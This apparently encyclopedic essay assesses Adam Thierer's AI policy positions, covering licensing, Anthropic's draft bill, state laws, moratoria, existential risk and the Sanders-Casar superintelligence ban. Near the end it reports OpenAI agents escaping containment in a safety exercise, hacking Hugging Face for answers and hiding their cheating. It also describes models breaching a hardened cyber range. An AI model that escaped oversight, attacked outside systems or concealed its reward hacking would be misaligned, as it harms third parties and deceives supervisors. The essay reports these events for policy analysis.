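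### A licence for only the largest developers

Much of the argument about generality no longer applies if a licence covers only a few companies. Anthropic suggested such a threshold in a June 2026 policy framework, though for duties short of a licence. It would cover developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either had over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Chen Yuli, in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), counts five companies that meet these criteria: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

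Under a licence with that boundary, a start-up selling a legal research tool would need no approval, and the agency would need to understand frontier models but not music or policing. The cost would fall on incumbents, which answers the most common complaint about entry barriers. A young company would face the barrier only as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders.

Regulatory capture could get worse, however. Five companies can organise more easily than five hundred, and they would employ most of the people qualified to inspect them. The government could also use a licence to punish a company it disliked. Thierer raised a similar concern in June 2026, after the takedown of an Anthropic model. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026), he described a "vibe shift" in an administration that seemed intent on "taking down Anthropic", and he warned about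 the position of "politically unfavored actors". This concern is now probably his best argument against a licence for the largest developers, and it doesn't depend on AI being general or on start-ups being poor.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the bill would work. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the laboratories' models. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

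The government would have to prove its case, as Thierer thinks it should. The draft's tests also resemble the five conditions that he and his co-authors set out in 2017 for departing from permissionless innovation.

| Thierer's condition | Test in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Foreseeable |
| Tangible | Over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
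| Immediate | Imminent |
| Irreversible | None |
| Catastrophic | The same damage threshold, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control |

The draft follows Thierer's rule about who must prove the danger, but it asks for somewhat less proof than he does. Its standards for probability and irreversibility are easier to meet, and he might not call a billion dollars of damage a catastrophe. Its compulsory evaluations are harder to reconcile with his views because he has long opposed mandatory audits, though his 2025 testimony did allow for new federal transparency requirements.

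Safety advocates thought the draft asked for far too much proof. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. He preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

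These criticisms show how Thierer's burden of proof can fail, because the government has to prove that a model is dangerous while the developer holds most of the evidence and chooses who examines it. By the time officials could show a judge that a risk was imminent, they might have little time left to act. Chen notes that no publicly disclosed AI incident had reached the draft's threshold. Putting the burden of proof on critics is much easier to defend when they can see the evidence, so Thierer has a reason to support stronger disclosure than he usually does.

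Anthropic said the bill's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The head of its federal affairs team, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Thierer's AI policy forecast of November 4, published less than three weeks after the leak, does not mention the draft. His most closely related comment came in June, before the leak. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports that he and Chilson criticised the "escalation of government intervention" against the company, arguing that even readers who disliked its regulatory strategy should object. A requirement to persuade a judge would address part of that complaint.

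### The patchwork of state laws

While Congress debated, states began to pass their own AI laws, and Thierer turned much of his attention to them. He argues that a "patchwork" of 50 sets of rules would raise costs, especially for small companies without legal departments. State bills define "high-risk", "developer" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. A large state can also set policy for the others, because companies that sell nationally tend to follow the strictest rule.

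He supports the argument with counts of bills. *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025) gives a total of 743 for 2024 and more than 900 for the first three months of 2025. By May, the 2025 total had passed 1,000. These figures count bills introduced, and most bills never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 measures that states adopted or enacted in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total. They included a North Dakota ban on using robots to stalk people, a New York rule that state agencies publish details of their automated decision tools, and Montana's new "right to compute" law, which protects access to computing. Thierer recommends the Montana law to other states.

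A few laws do place heavy demands on companies. Colorado's, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Employers would have to assess their systems, tell applicants that software was involved, and give rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal. Polis worried about the cost and asked Congress to override state laws like it. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Thierer testified against a similar bill in Virginia, which the legislature passed but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed in March 2025.

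Colorado's notices would give rejected job applicants information they often can't get under existing discrimination law. Thierer wants Congress to block state audit and assessment rules but let states punish discrimination after the fact. He would need some other way for applicants to find out that they had been discriminated against.

### The learning-period moratorium

Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. Governments would pass no new AI-specific rules for a set time, while existing law still applied and officials learned which problems were real. His original version covered both federal and state rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a narrower version that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Thierer defended it in *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, saying states could still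 pass technology-neutral rules that did not interfere with "interstate algorithmic commerce". That exception is large because nearly every AI service crosses state lines.

Thierer cites two precedents, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. The tax act stopped states from taxing internet access or singling out online sales for special taxes, but they could still regulate online businesses in other ways. The space act created a learning period that limited federal rules on the safety of passengers who had accepted the risk. Companies still needed a federal licence to launch, because a rocket can hurt people on the ground who never agreed to that risk. A comparable AI law would be much less permissive than the one Thierer supported.

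On June 30, 2025, Thierer endorsed a compromise between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn to shorten the moratorium. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

Thierer's admiration for trial and error can support an argument against the moratorium, because a state law tests a rule on a small scale. Colorado passed a law, saw problems and delayed it. In a decade without new state rules, officials would learn a good deal about AI without finding out which rules work.

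He replies that a state is not a proper laboratory when its experiment binds everyone else. This argument is convincing for frontier models, since a company can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. It is much weaker for hiring or school software, which companies can adapt to local rules as employers already do with wage laws. The cost to small companies is weakest as an objection to frontier laws, which usually exempt them. California's frontier law of September 2025 places its main duties on the largest developers, who must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic's draft federal bill took its damage thresholds from California, so at least one state experiment has already informed a federal proposal.

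### Preemption after the Senate vote

In his September 2025 testimony, Thierer offered Congress a second option, federal preemption, which would permanently override particular state laws. He would start by preempting state rules on frontier models and algorithmic bias. States would keep control of how their own police, schools and election offices use AI.

In December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force still has to win its cases.

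In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that paired preemption with federal duties. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years states could not enforce laws aimed at model development. This is close to what Thierer had asked for. But when the press reported that the White House might offer technology companies preemption in return for their support for online safety bills, Josh Withrow and Thierer called it a bad deal in R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026).

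As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a moratorium nor general preemption. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts investigations and subpoenas from them rather than comprehensive legislation. He expects states to add more laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, to begin regulating robots, and to attach more conditions to new data centres. He thinks small application companies would bear much of the cost, and he worries that open-source AI would be harmed.

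Other free-market analysts are more hopeful. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that members who want strict rules will need a bill that Trump won't veto, which could push them towards a light one. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Thierer's forecast concerns only comprehensive legislation, so a narrow law on frontier models, like the FRONTIER Act, could pass without contradicting it. Such a law might also settle the part of the patchwork of state laws where his case for a single national rule is strongest.

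## Existential risk, the 2023 pause letter and proposed bans on superintelligence

Thierer's case for trial and error is weakest where a single mistake could kill everyone. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". A regulator can wait for early crashes to show that a car is faulty, but no one could use the evidence from an accident that killed everyone.

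In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been good for humanity, or a mixture of good and bad, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, he imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. He suggested that if people keep inventing, they will eventually draw a black ball, and that only much stronger policing and global governance could then save them.

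Bostrom listed five possible protections: keeping dangerous information from spreading, restricting materials, deterring wrongdoers, assessing risks more carefully, and using surveillance to stop attacks before they happen. He thought halting invention was unrealistic and preferred to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls Bostrom's work the most important on the subject and builds his reply around the five protections.

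### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later bill, quotes the letter's demands that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

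Thierer replied on April 6 with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution. In AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), they argued that a pause would help authoritarian competitors like China and delay medical advances, such as the early detection of strokes and cancers that they had seen at the Cleveland Clinic. They thought existing law could deal with most problems as they arose.

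The next day, in Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), Thierer endorsed a Bloomberg editorial. Its writers doubted that a six-month pause would make much difference, but feared that it would turn into general opposition to progress.

The laboratories did not pause, and they have since released many systems far more capable than GPT-4. More than a billion people now use AI, and no disaster on the scale the signatories feared has occurred. GPT-4 was evidently far too low a threshold for a pause. But this record provides little evidence about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

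### What Yudkowsky proposed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

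Yudkowsky meant that the bombed country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He was not proposing to use them first, as he clarified on March 31. The essay that AEI published a week later correctly described airstrikes that "might precipitate the exchange of nuclear weapons". But the following day Thierer wrote on his blog that Yudkowsky thought governments might "be open to the use of nuclear weapons". He misstated the point again in the June study, which referred to airstrikes "potentially even with nuclear weapons". A year later he and two co-authors quoted the original sentence accurately.

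Thierer could have made his objection without exaggerating. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start a catastrophic war, and Yudkowsky invited critics to argue that his plan did not justify the force it would require. The signatories of the pause letter had not proposed airstrikes, so this objection does not apply to them.

### A narrow definition and an exception for weapons

Thierer wants people to reserve the word "existential" for threats to human survival. He thinks critics who apply it to social media trivialise the term and draw attention away from graver dangers. Bostrom's broader definition also includes disasters that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's future.

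Thierer's definition is clearer, but he doesn't keep to it. In a draft of the study, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, he wrote that the greatest existential risk would be to block further innovation. The published study quotes a writer who calls global totalitarianism an existential risk, and Thierer also applies the word "existential" to a country letting its military technology fall behind. These outcomes could be terrible, but most versions of them would leave humanity alive. The narrow definition does cover Yudkowsky's fear that literally everyone will die.

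In the study, Thierer makes an exception for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding. He calls their risks "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" and accepts that "some degree" of precautionary regulation may be necessary. He thinks three of Bostrom's protections might help: restricting key materials, deterring wrongdoers and assessing risks more carefully.

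Those three adjectives, "tangible", "irreversible" and "catastrophic", are from a list of five that Thierer and his co-authors used in 2017 to describe when precaution is justified. He has left out "highly probable" and "immediate". An AI system that escaped control and killed everyone would also be irreversible and catastrophic, so only "tangible" could distinguish drones from superintelligence. Thierer explains that drones are physical objects that people can track, while superintelligence is a far more open-ended problem. That difference makes drones easier to regulate but not more dangerous.

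### Controlling compute

A pause on advanced AI would in practice mean limiting compute. Thierer thinks governments would find this much harder than controlling uranium because computer code has no physical form. He cites the observation, from a 2016 article, that people could do AI research at home on standard hardware. He also quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who noted that computing power is easy to get and has countless uses that no moratorium would forbid.

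People can do useful research at home, but they can't train a frontier model there. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman cite a projection that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since 2022. Thierer accepts that narrow export controls can be useful, though he expects other sellers to help buyers evade them.

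Villasenor's point about uses has held up better. An inspector can find a data centre without knowing whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. To tell the difference, governments would need access to the operator's records, or chips that could report how they were being used. A fixed limit would also become less effective as training methods improved. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years, and many more organisations could afford to build it. Yudkowsky foresaw this and wanted the limit to fall over time.

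Open-weight models make control even harder. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, change it and run it on far fewer chips than its training required. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American systems by only months. Governments could still monitor the data centres where companies train these models, but they would have to act before release.

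If only the United States halted development, equally capable models might appear elsewhere within a few months. Thierer's preferred remedies would also fail, because no court or regulator can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

### Surveillance, force and the loss of useful tools

Thierer's strongest language is about surveillance. He doubts that every country would let a global body watch its scientists in real time, and he thinks such a system would discourage useful research and invite repression. This objection is powerful in Bostrom's imagined world, where anyone might build a bomb at home, but much weaker while training AI requires giant data centres, because inspectors could watch buildings and chip sales instead of people. It would become strong again if training became cheap enough to do almost anywhere.

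He also fears that governments might resort to sabotage or bombing if inspection failed. His example of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer virus, probably made by the United States and Israel, that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment. It may have delayed Iran, but it also spread to computers elsewhere. Thierer warns that similar attacks on AI projects could escalate into war. Governments can try sanctions first, but a country determined to build superintelligence might put up with them.

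Stopping AI would also deprive people of a means of dealing with other dangers. Thierer quotes a 2021 national commission that called facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI "an invitation to disaster." This is a strong reason not to ban AI altogether, but a weaker one against limiting only the largest new training runs, since defenders could keep using and improving existing systems. They would be at a disadvantage only if an adversary ignored the limit and built a much better system.

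### Rival states and the alternative to a treaty

Thierer's case centres on that possibility. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to join the 1997 treaty against landmines. Thierer continued to oppose binding agreements in "The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties" (January 2025), which he wrote with Keegan McBride.

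The best counterexample to his argument is in his own study, where he reports that the number of nuclear weapons in the world fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000 by the time he wrote. He says nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to treaties and how much to the enormous cost of making the weapons. He adds that material costs would not limit the spread of AI in the same way, but that has turned out to be wrong for frontier training. If high costs made nuclear agreements easier to keep, they should also help with agreements on frontier AI.

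Rivals' incentives also depend on what they believe about the danger. If they see advanced AI as an ordinary weapon, they can expect to gain an advantage by secretly breaking an agreement. A government would have no reason to cheat if it were sure that the AI would escape its builders' control and kill everyone, but one that put the chance of disaster at 5% might still gamble. Thierer's forecast that rivals will not comply therefore assumes that they will judge the risk to be fairly small, or at least worth taking.

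Instead of a ban, Thierer recommends international soft law and constant communication, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. He also favours agreements among small groups of countries, such as the ten-member Digital Nations group and the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), neither of which includes China. He suggests that a new AI body could imitate the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that agency inspects nuclear sites under legally binding agreements, which go well beyond soft law.

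Presidents Trump and Xi tried the first part of this advice in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke, in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), reported that Trump said there was agreement that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries committed to keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

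The talks show that the two main rivals are willing to discuss limits. Neither country has publicly given up any capability or accepted inspections, so Thierer's prediction about bans still stands. The same month, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Thierer and many of his critics agree that these weapons warrant some precaution, but the governments left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat.

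### Evidence about the size of the risk

These are all arguments that controls would fail or do harm, and they have no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. If Thierer is right about controls and Yudkowsky is right about the danger, humanity is in serious trouble, and Thierer's "muddle through" would be a poor plan.

Thierer addresses the size of the risk mainly through a historical comparison. In 1951 Bertrand Russell warned that human life might end before 2000 unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons, though he also allowed for a collapse into barbarism or something unforeseeable. No such government emerged, and people survived. Russell's forecast is a good warning against confidence, but survival doesn't show that the danger was small, because only survivors could look back and make the comparison. Governments also spent part of those decades negotiating the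 kinds of treaty that Thierer doubts would work for AI.

Thierer asks critics to bring evidence instead of worst-case hypotheticals. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published such evidence in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had secured the network and planted no weaknesses in it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

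The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the models did original security research, and only eight months earlier a model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network for the first time. The tests are good evidence of a dangerous ability, but very little evidence about whether a model would use it against its developers' wishes.

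Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a more directly relevant incident from earlier in the year, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. This was far from human extinction, and people could study the failure afterwards, as Thierer would hope. But AI systems had deceived their supervisors and attacked an outside company, which critics in 2023 could only predict.

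The institute's tests also suggest a partial answer to Bostrom. Researchers found a dangerous ability before it had harmed anyone, so they did not have to choose between waiting for a disaster and banning the technology. Testing works this way only if testers get access to the model in time and it behaves the same during the test as it does in use.

### Technopanic

Thierer calls exaggerated fear of technology "technopanic". Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, define it as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. They say its signs include talk of godlike machines and the end times, repeated references to films like *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the drawbacks of those controls. They accept that calling a reaction a technopanic does not prove the technology harmless,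 and that many critics of AI argue calmly.

The term helps explain why newspapers prefer the most frightening story. It also gives some reason to be cautious about such stories, since people have often panicked about inventions that turned out to be fairly safe. But it describes how people talk about a danger, and people can be hysterical about a danger that is real.

Yudkowsky's article shows several signs of a panic, since it is apocalyptic and demands extreme controls, but he is frank about the downsides of enforcement. He also makes a technical argument. Developers train AI systems but cannot read the systems' aims from the billions of numbers inside them, and a system more capable than its makers might pursue aims they did not intend. If it could prevent them from correcting it, they would have to get its aims right on the first critical try. A critic could reply that developers will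 learn to inspect those numbers, that failures in weaker systems will teach them enough, or that capable systems won't resist correction, but calling the argument a panic does not answer it.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also put the physicist Max Tegmark in their collection of extreme rhetoric. He wrote that superintelligence might drive humanity extinct because it was competent and its goals conflicted with ours, and that it need not be evil or conscious to do so. His language is alarming, but he was correcting the *Terminator* picture of AI that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complain about.

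### SB 1047 and later state laws

In 2024 California's legislature tried to deal with catastrophic risk without a pause or a treaty. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training, developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill also required them to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as a mass-casualty attack, and the state could have sued them if they failed. Thierer opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

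Thierer's warnings about global surveillance and war barely apply to a law like this, which would mostly have had officials read companies' documents. He has to rely on his more general objections to the cost of regulation and the patchwork of state laws. California's narrower 2025 law and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, let developers decide when to train and release a model.

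### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

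The sponsors say in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) that they want to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. They cite the Hugging Face attack, and Casar says cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill's supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

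Thierer and Thielman call the bill authoritarian and say it contains some of the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation. They use the $10.3 trillion build-out to show how much investment a pause would put at risk. But companies could still use many of their data centres to run existing models, and planned spending is a poor measure of what the public would gain. Thierer and Thielman also say the bill contradicts Sanders's proposals to take half of the leading AI companies into public ownership and share their profits. A pause would shrink those profits, but a government can consistently want a share of an industry's income while banning its most dangerous product.

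The definition of superintelligence is a more serious weakness. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that merely matches people human-level AI. Leading models already match or beat skilled people at a good deal of mathematics, programming and research, so a court might decide that the ban covers products already on sale. The bill's other test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what the sponsors fear.

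The Sanders-Casar bill's ban also has no end date. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have supported a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. Their version would put the burden of proof on developers, the reverse of Thierer's approach, but would give them a way to meet it. Under the bill, even a developer that proved its system safe would need Congress to change the law.

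The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight of AI, and he could veto the bill even if the new Congress passed it. If it did become law, Thierer's argument about rivals would fully apply, because American companies would have to stop at once while diplomats were still trying to persuade other countries to do the same.
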